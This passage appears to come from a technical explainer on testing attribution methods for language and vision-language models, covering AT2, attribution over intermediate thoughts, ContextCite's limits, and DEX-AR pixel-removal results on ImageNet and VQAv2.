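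score(s) = Σ θₕ · (attention that head h gives to s, averaged over the response)

where θₕ is a learned weight for each head. New responses then need no removals. AT2 did about as well as methods that run many removals for each response, at a fraction of the cost. But it learns to predict the effects of removal, so good results on the top-k drop and the LDS don't show that it avoids the problems of redundancy and prior knowledge.

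Cohen-Wang and colleagues also apply AT2 to models that write out intermediate thoughts before they answer. In thought attribution, the sources are sentences of those thoughts, and the test removes some of them while keeping the final answer fixed. Redundancy is likely to matter, since thoughts often restate earlier steps. Similarly, if a tester removes a document but keeps thoughts that quote the relevant line, the answer stays probable even though the fact first came from the document. Generating new thoughts without the document would show that the answer depends on it, but the answer might then change for other reasons.

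Most of this evidence comes from small models and short prompts. ContextCite's main experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and left out articles that didn't fit into 8,192 tokens, though a smaller experiment used a model with 70 billion parameters. The tests also require the probability that the model assigns to a response supplied by the tester, and many commercial services don't provide this probability.

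### Images in the prompt

For vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, the context includes an image. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) tests heatmaps by replacing up to 90% of the pixels, in order of rank, with the dataset's average colour. It measures the perplexity of the correct answer, which rises as the model finds that answer less probable. It then divides this by the perplexity on the intact image and takes the area under the curve of that ratio as more pixels are replaced. A good heatmap should give a large area when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first and a small one when the lowest-ranked are replaced first. Unlike ContextCite, this test tracks the correct answer even if the model gave a different one, so it can measure what the model needs to answer correctly instead of what led to its actual response.

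On ImageNet photographs and the BakLLaVA model, the paper's own method, DEX-AR, scored 18.10 when the pixels it ranked most important were removed first and 2.48 when the least important were removed first. Integrated Gradients scored 13.50 and 12.77, so removing the pixels it ranked lowest did almost as much damage as removing those it ranked highest, possibly because its speckled heatmaps scatter the removed pixels. The large scores may be partly due to the published formula, which takes the exponential of the perplexity before dividing, so that a rise in perplexity from 2 to 5 counts as a factor of 20 instead of 2.5.

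On VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, removing pixels had almost no effect. The curve runs from 0 to 0.9, so a heatmap would score 0.9 if removing the pixels it ranked highest had no effect. With the model LLaVA-1.5, all eight methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93 when the most important pixels were removed first. Averaged over the curve, removing them barely lowered the probability of the correct answer, probably because the model could often guess it from the question.
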